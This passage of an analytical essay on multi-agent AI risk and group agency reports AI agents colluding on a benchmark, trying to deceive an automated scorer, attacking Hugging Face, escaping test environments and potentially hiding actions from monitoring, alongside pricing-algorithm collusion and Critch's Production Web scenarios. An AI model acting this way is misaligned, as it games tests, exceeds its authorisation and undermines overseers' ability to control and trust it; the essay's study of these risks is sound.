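These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would be far too slow for most shops. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues (2022) examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate cause for alarm about its use in real markets. Language models partly overcome this objection because their training already covers a good deal about commerce. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. The instructions asked each agent to pursue long-run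 profit and did not mention collusion. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents' prices rose above the competitive level, and small, innocent-looking changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far above it they went. The agents' written notes suggested that avoiding a price war was part of the reason. A manager could therefore cause this behaviour unknowingly through the wording of the instructions.

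Evidence from real shops is more limited. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there. Where two or three stations competed locally, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. Margins did not rise at stations that adopted it but had no local competitor. We would expect this pattern if the software weakened competition. However, the researchers could not examine the software itself, and they had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices.

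### What OpenAI's agents did together

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents began working together without permission. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, used the records of about 1,300 agents to reconstruct what happened next (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

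OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

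Most of this work was aimed at getting a passing score on impossible tasks. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had inferred from the benchmark's published description that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive this scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI used no such scorer, and an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag.

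The agents divided the work among themselves. One with an unusually large budget took over the notes of the agent that had first asked for help, and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. Agents also developed signals for holding or vetoing actions that affected shared equipment, but sometimes ignored these signals. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but might help the others learn something about the scorer. Agents recruiting for these experiments looked for others that had little budget left, and pressed reluctant ones with messages such as "please honor commit".

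The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same project. The agents were looking for records of earlier test runs there that would show how the scorer worked. After one of them made progress on 11 July, hundreds dropped other work to join, and over 90% of the agents active on the board during that period took part. They acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the activity was outside the task and unethical. Early the next day, a large number of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, most likely because an outside process ended their runs. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

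This account is limited because the three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and they could not question the main model. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material for them, and the same model also ran about 5% of the agents under investigation. The investigators found that the reading agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. It is not clear that the shared model caused this, but the Gradient Institute warns about this sort of checker.

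### How well the incident fits the argument

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the August reports superseded early public accounts of one system that had strayed in pursuit of its test. The later version fits the pipeline argument better because it involves several agents, which OpenAI gave separate tasks and did not ask to form a group. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

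The behaviour also came back after an interruption. Agents were already leaving each other messages in June. Because of a security problem, OpenAI replaced the system that stored the messages on 6 July, which erased them all. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents in the new test had begun exchanging messages again, and that evening another agent set up the main message board without knowing there had been an earlier one. This resembles Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, since different agents carried out the steps each time. Ethan Mollick writes in his newsletter One Useful Thing that the people who rebuilt the system had not understood how the agents were using the old one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

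But each agent was already pursuing a goal with great persistence on its own, and on impossible tasks many had started looking for ways to cheat before they found each other. They had the same kind of task, and about 95% of them ran on the same internal model, so it isn't very surprising that they had the same ideas, including the mistaken one about the scorer. They had also read the same description and told each other their conclusions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the error came from the shared model.

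The group also had planners. Nobody appointed them in advance, but coordinators emerged, and the attack subsided after they stopped. Wijk and colleagues also attribute the decline to the agents' failure to find anything useful about the scorer. The agents' willingness to cooperate may have predated the attack. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but whether that explains the behaviour was outside the scope of the inquiry.

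The setting was also unusual. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The models were also operating under reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

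A retailer whose forecasting and payment programs do only what their settings allow therefore has little to fear from this kind of coordination. The risk is greater if it replaces them with general-purpose agents that look for another way when the first one fails. Mollick points out that nobody had set up any of the 700 agents to ask a person for anything. That was reasonable in a test of isolated agents, but he suspects the same arrangement is becoming the default elsewhere because full automation is the easy option.

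### Risk at the level of the group

Researchers had warned about groups of agents before the incident. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the possible failures by the agents' objectives. Agents with the same objective may fail to coordinate, as when two cars swerve into each other's path. Agents with partly opposed objectives may come into conflict even though they would all do better by cooperating. Agents may also cooperate when people need them to compete or to check each other, which the paper calls collusion. The pricing programs colluded in this sense, and so did OpenAI's agents, which worked together against the test they were supposed to take separately.

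The report then lists seven factors that make such failures more likely. They include destabilising dynamics, such as the loop in the Flash Crash, and network effects, including the spread of errors and the correlated failure of similar systems. Another is "emergent agency", the possibility that a group develops goals or abilities that none of its members has. On this view, a laboratory could test every agent separately, find each one safe, and still know little about how they will behave together. The OpenAI incident supports the claim about abilities but provides little evidence of new goals, since each agent had been trying to get a passing score from the start.

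*Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, could first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that pass work to each other. Much safety research assumes instead that it will arrive as a single system. In a patchwork, one agent might find a company's accounts, another extract the figures and a third run the analysis, together producing a report that none of them could have written alone. Such a network could become generally capable without anyone noticing, because no developer would have built or tested the whole. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safeguards on the transactions between agents as well as on the agents themselves.

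*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency can emerge in a system as a whole from interactions among people, much simpler agents and their surroundings. It is a position paper that draws its mechanisms from existing work in fields such as biology and psychology, and it does not claim to offer immediate solutions.

OpenAI's message board is only partial evidence for the patchwork idea. The agents specialised and together achieved things they probably could not have achieved alone. But nearly all of them were copies of one very capable model, whereas Tomašev and colleagues have in mind agents with complementary skills. Agents in that kind of network would be less likely to share a blind spot, but the network would be harder to examine as a whole because many companies would own its parts.

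## How competition keeps the process running

The companies that own the parts of such a network also compete with each other, and competition can undo a company's decision to slow down. Suppose the kitchen retailer finds some absurd orders and again asks a buyer to approve every purchase. Its rivals, which still place orders within two minutes, restock popular saucepans while the retailer has none to sell. After a bad quarter, the chief executive asks why purchasing has become so slow. Nobody at the rival firms wanted to interfere with her company's checks, but their speed gives her a reason to remove the approval step again.

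### A walk to a restaurant

This pattern fits Andrew Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, which has "a robust tendency to play out irrespective of which agents execute which steps". His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front tends to choose the route, and different people may be in front at different times.

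Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade her to leave the group. Critch thinks some processes that could lead to an AI catastrophe may work the same way. Aligning or shutting down one company's system may not be enough, and may even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies operate.

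He doesn't think such processes are always bad. He endorses a proposal to have regulators compete in a kind of market to control AI risks, because he thinks this competition would be a protective RAAP. He also advises against treating a RAAP as an agent, because he expects the confusion to outweigh the benefit.

The walkers in the restaurant example all want to eat there, so it is no surprise that they arrive. Critch's other stories are harder to explain because they are about outcomes that nobody wants.

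### The Production Web

In the first version of Critch's main story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies turn it into software that advises managers. The software works so well that managers let it run their staff directly. Companies that hold back begin to fall behind. The most automated ones, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs no input from other companies. One of them builds a version of the software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

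People get many cheap goods, so they have little to complain about in court. Banks run by humans are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave regulators without a paper trail. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing the wrong objectives, the factories are well defended and everyone relies on them for basic needs. Production continues until it has used up or destroyed things that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

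In the second version, companies automate engineers first and managers later. In the third, some banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. Some countries require less reporting and attract more of the companies, and their economies boom. The stricter countries then loosen their rules or lose importance. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the whole system down, but the governments see no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

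The three stories differ in the order of events and in who takes each step. In all of them, people lose control as machines take over more of the work, and competition in production rewards each further step. Banks and governments have to fall behind at some point, but it doesn't matter when they do or which company outpaces them.

The three stories illustrate what it would mean for a process to be robust, but they don't show that their shared ending is likely, since Critch chose it each time. Readers still have to decide whether competition is as strong in reality as in the stories.

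A shorter story, about two countries with systems for detecting an enemy attack, shows how little a human check can add. In one version, each system retaliates automatically. In the other, officers monitor the system, but they have public instructions to retaliate with everything if it reports an attack, so they have nothing to decide. In both versions, one system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone.

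### Competition as a control loop

Critch suggests that a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it going, and that in the Production Web this loop is competitive pressure. Competition gives negative feedback to a firm that departs from the fastest way of producing, because the firm loses business until it returns to that way or shrinks. The loop maintains a trend towards faster production with fewer people involved.

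The loop can work even if no manager ever changes her mind. In an industry of ten equal-sized firms, nine might grow by 10% a year while the tenth keeps its human checks and grows by 5%. The tenth firm's share of the market would fall from 10% to 6.5% after ten years, and to below 3% after thirty. The firm would be much bigger and still have its checks, but a far smaller share of the industry's work would pass through a human check.

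This is why Critch doubts that fixing one firm would be enough. If a government shut down the worst company in the Production Web, the others would take over its customers. If engineers made that company's software serve human interests better but also made it slower, customers would move to its rivals. Both outcomes depend on rivals being able to do the same work. Shutting down a company with the only system of its kind might stop the process, at least until someone else builds another.

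Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who helped Critch with the concept, says that "agent-agnostic" refers to cases where roles in a market explain the outcome better than the choices of particular firms. He would therefore ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies have captured their regulators. He thinks disaster is most likely to come from particular market failures that may call for new antitrust action against AI firms.

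Critch recommends combining two remedies. The first is to make sure that the agents strongly prefer not to push humans aside. The second is to reduce the pressure to produce and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He acknowledges that more work is needed to determine how much pressure would be tolerable in a given industry.

Critch once worked as an algorithmic stock trader, and his stories may fit financial markets better than most of the economy. A later reviewer of his post objected that nearly all the scenarios assume a large part of the economy can and does always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a firm that automates too much. The software company that He and colleagues studied is a mild example, because people there still reviewed most changes almost a year into the drive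 to double output. The reviewer expected that developing the scenarios further could answer most of these objections, but the objections do suggest that the loop is slower and less reliable than the stories imply.

### A game with ten firms

A simple game shows how firms can arrive at an outcome that all of them dislike. Ten firms each have a human check in their pipelines. A firm that drops its check gains 3, say €3 million a year, but the errors that then get through cost every one of the ten firms 1, including the firm itself. If $k$ of the other nine firms have dropped their checks, a firm's result is

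$$\text{keep: } -k \qquad\qquad \text{drop: } 3 - 1 - k = 2 - k.$$

| Other firms without a check | Result if it keeps its own | Result if it drops its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

Dropping the check is better by 2 in every row, so a firm doesn't need to guess what the others will do. If all ten drop it, each ends at −7, when each could have had 0 by all keeping it. If only one firm still keeps the check, it is worse off than the others, at −9, and it still gains 2 by dropping it.

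More generally, let $g$ be a firm's gain from dropping the check, $c$ the cost this imposes on each firm, and $n$ the number of firms. A firm benefits from dropping the check if $g > c$, but all the firms end up worse off if they all drop it and $g < nc$. With the numbers above, any gain between 1 and 10 meets both conditions.

The result depends on several assumptions. The check has to prevent real harm. If the buyer approves everything anyway, the firms can all drop her approval and each gain 3. Each firm also looks only at its own accounts, chooses once, and can't bind the others. The gain stays at 3 however many firms have dropped their checks, which is a generous assumption. If the 3 consists entirely of business taken from the other nine firms, the gains cancel out when every firm drops its check, and each ends at −10. If customers preferred careful suppliers enough to bring the gain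 below 1, no firm would drop its check.

A binding agreement solves the problem if the penalty for breaking it is more than 2, and it doesn't have to include every firm. If four firms bind themselves to keep their checks and the other six drop theirs, the four end at −6, which is better than the −7 they would get if all ten dropped them. But the six outsiders end at −3, so every firm would prefer to let others sign. A company that owned four of the ten businesses would keep its checks without any agreement, because dropping one of them would gain it 3 and lose it 4. Breaking up large firms could therefore make this problem worse, which complicates Gilbert's call for antitrust action. But the game leaves out harm to people outside the industry, which a monopoly may also ignore.

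Liability makes the firm that caused the harm pay for it. Each dropped check costs the other nine firms 9 in total, so a firm would keep its check if it expected to pay more than two ninths of that, or about 22%. That share is easy to reach if the victims can trace the harm, but it would be hard to reach for the absurd orders at the kitchen retailer, where nobody is accountable for the whole chain.

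Repeated play helps as well. Suppose the firms meet every year and each keeps its check as long as all the others do. A firm that breaks ranks gains 2 in the first year, after which everyone drops their checks and it loses 7 in every later year. If $\delta$ is the value it puts on a euro next year compared with a euro now, breaking ranks doesn't pay as long as

$$2 < \frac{7\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \delta > \frac{2}{9}.$$

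Almost any firm is more patient than this, but the others have to notice when a firm stops checking. An outsider can hardly distinguish a buyer who reads the orders from one who just signs them, and a firm that expects never to be found out has no reason to keep its promise. Repetition alone also doesn't bring the checks back once all ten firms have dropped them, because a firm that restores its own check while the others do nothing sees its payoff fall from −7 to −9.

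### Would aligned systems let this happen?

The game assumes that each firm acts in its owners' interest. In a long argument under Critch's post, commenters mainly debated whether this could be true of the companies in the Production Web.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thought the stories described an ordinary alignment failure, because the management programs don't pursue the goals of their users and owners. She agreed that several well-aligned systems could still get into conflicts that leave all of them worse off. But she argued that people who had such systems could ask them to design better ways of cooperating, so aligning each system with its owner might be enough to solve the cooperation problem.

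Paul Christiano made a similar objection about particular decisions. He asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would aim to maximise production itself, when shareholders want the proceeds. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading, since the outcome would be catastrophic for the companies too. And he argued that if food and oxygen were running out, aligned machines should put as much effort into securing them as into supplying electricity.

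Critch replied that it would happen gradually. At first, an automated chief executive meets regularly with the board to check that it is doing what they want. The board then finds that the meetings slow the company down, and orders fewer of them. The program may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, partly, Critch said, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In summary, he said that each part of the web is aligned well enough that the people who deal with it let it continue, while the web as a whole is misaligned with human culture.

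Christiano didn't accept that such a program was aligned. He considered keeping somebody happy with each decision while drifting away from what they want a central example of the failure that alignment research is supposed to prevent. A system that returns its owner's property only when the owner checks on it every day is misaligned.

The dispute is partly about a word and partly about facts. Christiano thinks a well-aligned system could act quickly, without check-ins, and still do what the board would have wanted. Critch thinks the check-ins are part of what keeps it aligned. Another commenter suggested the disagreement might depend on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, a program that skips it starts out only slightly misaligned, but if it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the original alignment was never very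 good.

The objection is strong against the Production Web, where the companies' systems are capable enough to run everything and could presumably be used to forecast the outcome. It is much weaker against the kitchen retailer, because none of its four programs contains any information about the owners' overall goals, so none could warn the board. In a pipeline like that, only the human checks compare the result with the company's wider aims, and competition puts direct pressure on the company to weaken those checks.

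### How much it costs to keep human values

Christiano also argued that competition of this kind is too weak to be dangerous, because taking care of people is cheap. Suppose people save and invest 99% of their income on average, while one person saves only 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share of the world's wealth would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the fall is closer to a third, which makes his point stronger, and the person ends up nearly 7,000 times as rich as before.

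Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny. He worried about the early period, when groups that ignore human values might gain small advantages that add up over time, each too small to alarm a regulator. In his example, a subculture in one country favours fully automated companies. The country becomes more productive and starts to threaten a rival, and the rival allows a similar subculture to grow so that it can keep up. Christiano asked why the power-seeking group would pull ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest to gain influence later. The two did not settle this.

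They were partly talking about different costs. Christiano's figures measure how much people consume. A human check causes a delay, and as in the retailer's purchasing cycle, a firm loses more from that delay as its machines get faster. Christiano's small figure is the relevant one if a system can be trusted without anyone approving each action. Otherwise, the firm has to bear the larger cost of waiting for people, and its incentive to remove the checks grows with every upgrade.

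Carl Shulman, another researcher who joined the discussion, thought that governments would step in. A few powers control most of the world economy, and they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them, a handful of leaders would have the motive and the means to force a slowdown. Shulman accepted that competition was the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, but he found the stories very hard to believe unless they involved a severe alignment failure. Critch's personal estimate was a 10% or greater chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would cause human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a takeover by a single system would. He had lowered both estimates over the preceding three years or so.

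### A million good decisions

Critch warned Christiano against treating alignment as all-or-nothing. He pointed out that 1 to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is not. It is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, which is effectively zero. He offered this as an illustration and did not claim that anyone can measure alignment to four decimal places.

To read it as a risk estimate, one has to assume that a system makes a million decisions, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong independently of the rest, and that a single error is fatal. The last assumption does most of the work. If only a fraction $f$ of errors are fatal, the chance of getting through all the decisions is

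$$(1 - 0.0001f)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-100f}.$$

There will be about 100 errors. The chance of survival is 37% if one error in a hundred is fatal, 90% if one in a thousand is, and 99% if one in ten thousand is. People make far more than a million imperfect decisions every day, and society survives because somebody can usually correct the mistakes.

Errors may not be independent either. Suppose copies of one model make a million decisions, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model has a flaw that spoils all of them. Otherwise nothing goes wrong. In this example, sharing a model makes failures rarer but much harder to recover from, because they all happen together.

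Critch's arithmetic is therefore a good argument for keeping the ability to catch and reverse errors, which keeps $f$ small, but a poor argument that nearly aligned systems are doomed. Competition tends to remove that ability when it removes human checks, so the two problems are more closely connected than they seemed in the debate. A week after Critch's post, Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) described what he expected to happen if alignment turned out to be hard, and he called Critch's story similar in many ways. They disagreed mostly about what to work on. Christiano thought better alignment techniques were the easiest way to make progress, while Critch wanted more researchers to study how companies and countries could bargain their way out of the race.

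### The pauses of 2026

Competition between leading AI companies is less strict than in the ten-firm game, since OpenAI slowed down on its own more than once in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning, which uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI made clear in its newsletter, *pacing our model development*, that it had not paused all research, training or products.

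In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some of these agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

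Outsiders could only partly check whether this was enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

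OpenAI also gave up a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help. OpenAI held it back because, in the company's words, it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI claimed that the new model beat Anthropic's best model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

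These events are evidence against the strictest version of the competition argument. OpenAI stopped valuable work without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. It also withdrew a model that could do more without supervision, an ability that competition is supposed to reward. In September, OpenAI said it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and cited the August pause as an example.

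The game can account for this if a firm bears enough of the harm itself, because a firm in the game keeps its check once its own share of the damage exceeds 3. Agents that break out of a laboratory's own test environment threaten the laboratory first, and OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pauses also caused little disruption. Together they lasted less than four weeks and covered only some of the training, and customers could go on using the existing products. They are weak evidence of what a company would do if safety required it to stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

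The fact that OpenAI resumed training doesn't show that competition drove it back, because a company that had simply fixed the problem would also have resumed. So we can't assume OpenAI was like the walker who wanders off and then hurries to rejoin the group. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra so close to a rival's stock-market debut is weak evidence that competition was the motive.

Anthropic also paused some of its training for a few weeks in 2026. In February, however, it had dropped its pledge to pause whatever its competitors did from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This rule makes sense for a firm that expects others to carry on, but if every leading laboratory followed it, at most one could pause at any time,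 and in a close race none would.

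## When a pipeline counts as an agent

People often talk about a market, a bureaucracy or a race between laboratories as if it wanted something. Such a race can go on even if every laboratory would like it to end, because each is waiting for the others to slow down. At the kitchen retailer, this way of talking could affect how a manager deals with the four connected programs. If she thinks of them as a machine with a fault, she will look for the fault, but if she thinks of them as an agent, she will expect them to get around whatever she does.

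So far, practical agency has meant only that a system steers towards an outcome and compensates for obstacles. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed more precise tests, and the retailer's pipeline does better on some than on others. To make the comparison fair, suppose that the retailer's ordering program, like the supermarket's, orders from the next supplier on a list whenever one fails to deliver.

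### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed taking the "intentional stance" toward a thing, which means treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and seeing whether this helps predict what it does. Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Dennett's criterion that an intentional system is anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". A volcano doesn't meet this criterion because physics predicts its behavior better than the intentional stance does.

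For the retailer, this means assuming that the pipeline wants plenty of saucepans in stock and believes the forecast. That assumption correctly predicts much of what the pipeline does. If a supplier's staff go on strike, the order will go elsewhere, and if a rival sells out and its customers switch, the orders will grow. But if a finance director lowers the limit for orders without a buyer's approval from €5,000 to €1,000, an agent that wanted full shelves might split a €4,000 order into four to avoid needing approval. The retailer's program places the same order as before, which then waits in the buyer's queue. Someone relying on the assumption would also have no reason to expect that price cuts meant to empty the warehouse can raise the forecast and bring in more stock.

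Someone who read the programs' settings could predict both results. Dennett called this the design stance, and for four programs with simple rules it works better than talk of goals. It probably wouldn't work better for fifty programs if some were AI agents whose behaviour nobody could work out from their settings. The same pipeline could therefore count as an agent under Dennett's test for an outsider but not for the engineer who built it.

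List avoids this problem by treating predictability as evidence of agency, not as agency itself. In his account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. The retailer's forecast, target stock levels and orders correspond at least roughly to these three features.

### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. By this definition, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe stops water well, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size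 if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,$$

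compared with 0.3 if it goes left. If an experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, the two numbers swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. The same happens if the ice gets so slippery that $p$ falls to 0.25. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a procedure. It marks a variable as a decision if the rule behind it responds to changes in how the world works further along. To separate goals from means, the experimenter cuts the link between a possible means and whatever it leads to. If the mouse wants to be on the right only because of the cheese, it will stop responding to changes in the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets any.

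This test is harder to pass than compensating for obstacles. A thermostat turns on the heater when a room gets cold, and it would keep doing so even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count an existing thermostat as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because designers who knew about the new heater would have built a different thermostat. They also count an AI training process as an agent if it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but they generally don't count the finished policy if nobody trains it further.

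Suppose the retailer's customers start to assume that cheap saucepans are badly made, so that price cuts reduce sales. A pricing program with a fixed rule will keep prices low as long as the warehouse is full. After a few bad weeks, the pricing team will probably notice and change the rule. The programs therefore pass the test only in combination with their staff, and the combined system adapts only as fast as the staff can meet and decide. A pricing program that keeps learning from its own sales can pass without the staff.

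Whether a pipeline counts as an agent also depends on how finely one divides it. A common way of training AI pairs an "actor", which chooses actions, with a "critic", which estimates how much reward each action will bring. They can be described as two agents, with the actor trying to follow the critic's advice and the critic trying to predict rewards accurately, or, in less detail, as a single agent trying to get rewards. Kenton and colleagues warn that somebody who models the critic as an agent but leaves out the actor's agency could wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world. An auditor at the retailer could similarly find that the forecasting model only tries to be accurate and the ordering program only follows the forecast, and wrongly conclude that nothing in the company is trying to fill the warehouse.

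The procedure can also make the opposite mistake and treat several agents as one. When a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent, an error Kenton and colleagues hope to fix. It might also treat four department heads with the same bonus scheme as a single agent. Tom Everitt, a co-author, wrote in a comment on zac_kenton's Alignment Forum post about the paper that its main value was in clarifying concepts, and that it hardly mattered whether anyone could build a practical detection method from it.

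### Boundaries and replacements

A robust agent-agnostic process runs its course no matter who carries out the steps. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch offers an informal test for readers who want to regard such a process as an agent. The process's boundary has to cut across the boundaries of the agents it runs on, and the process has to tend to keep working when somebody interferes with one of them.

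The retailer's pipeline meets the condition about boundaries. It includes a buyer's approvals but not her opinion of her boss or her plans for the weekend, and it includes each supplier's sales desk but not most of the supplier's business.

Whether the pipeline keeps working depends on which person or program is removed. If the buyer resigns, her replacement will be approving orders within a week or two, but if somebody switches off the forecasting model, the ordering program has nothing to work from and the pipeline stops. Critch's test concerns only the agents in a process, and a forecasting model hardly counts as one, but a manager trying to stop the pipeline will care about the model as well as the agents.

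Any competent IT department would try to fix this weakness, perhaps by adding a backup forecast, a second way to pay and a longer list of suppliers. Each of these precautions against breakdowns also helps the pipeline pass Critch's test. They help the pipeline keep running when a manager switches off one part and expects the rest to stop, even if nobody wanted it to resist interference.

### A purchase that two of three units would refuse

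*Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit, uses a puzzle called the discursive dilemma to show why a group can hold views of its own and be more than a convenient name for its members. A company that always did what most of its members wanted might be no more than such a name.

Suppose the retailer sets up three units to judge each proposed purchase. Each unit decides whether the supplier is reliable and whether the price is fair, and the rule is to buy only if both are true.

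| | Supplier reliable? | Price fair? | Would buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | yes | yes | yes |
| Unit B | yes | no | no |
| Unit C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two of the three units would refuse. But if the system takes a majority vote on each question and then applies the rule, it finds the supplier reliable and the price fair, and it buys. If it takes a majority vote on the purchase itself, it refuses, but its records then contain two findings that together require it to buy. No unit has made a mistake or contradicted itself.

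With a third question, such as whether the shop needs the goods at all, the system can even make a purchase that every unit would refuse. This happens if each unit objects to a different point, because each point still has a two-to-one majority in favour.

With two questions, the conflict arises only when one unit approves of everything, one objects only to the price, and one objects only to the supplier. There are six ways to assign these roles. If each answer is "yes" with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a conflict is

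$$6p^4(1-p)^2.$$

This probability is about 9% at $p = 0.5$, peaks at about 13% at $p = 2/3$, and falls to 4% at $p = 0.9$. At $p = 0.5$ the system buys in a quarter of all cases, and in three eighths of those most of its units would not buy. Real answers would be correlated, because a supplier that looks unreliable to one unit will often look unreliable to another, so these figures show only that the conflict need not be rare.

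List cites formal results showing that the problem is general. The members' attitudes may fully determine the group's attitudes, but a group can't always be rational if it settles each question only by what its members think about that question. To be rational, it sometimes has to accept a conclusion that few or none of its members share.

A majority rule alone is just arithmetic that a spreadsheet could do. List argues that to function as an agent, a group must also meet some standard of rationality as a whole and revise its beliefs when it learns something new. For example, if a second unit classifies the supplier as unreliable because of late deliveries, the system should stop placing orders that depended on the old finding.

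The retailer's original four programs don't meet this standard. When the warehouse is overfull, the pricing program treats saucepans as surplus, while the ordering program treats them as something to buy more of. Nothing in the chain detects the contradiction, so it goes uncorrected. The three units would bring the pipeline closer to List and Pettit's idea of a group agent, but only if somebody also connected their findings to the rest of the chain and kept the whole pipeline consistent.

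### Thermostats, markets and firms

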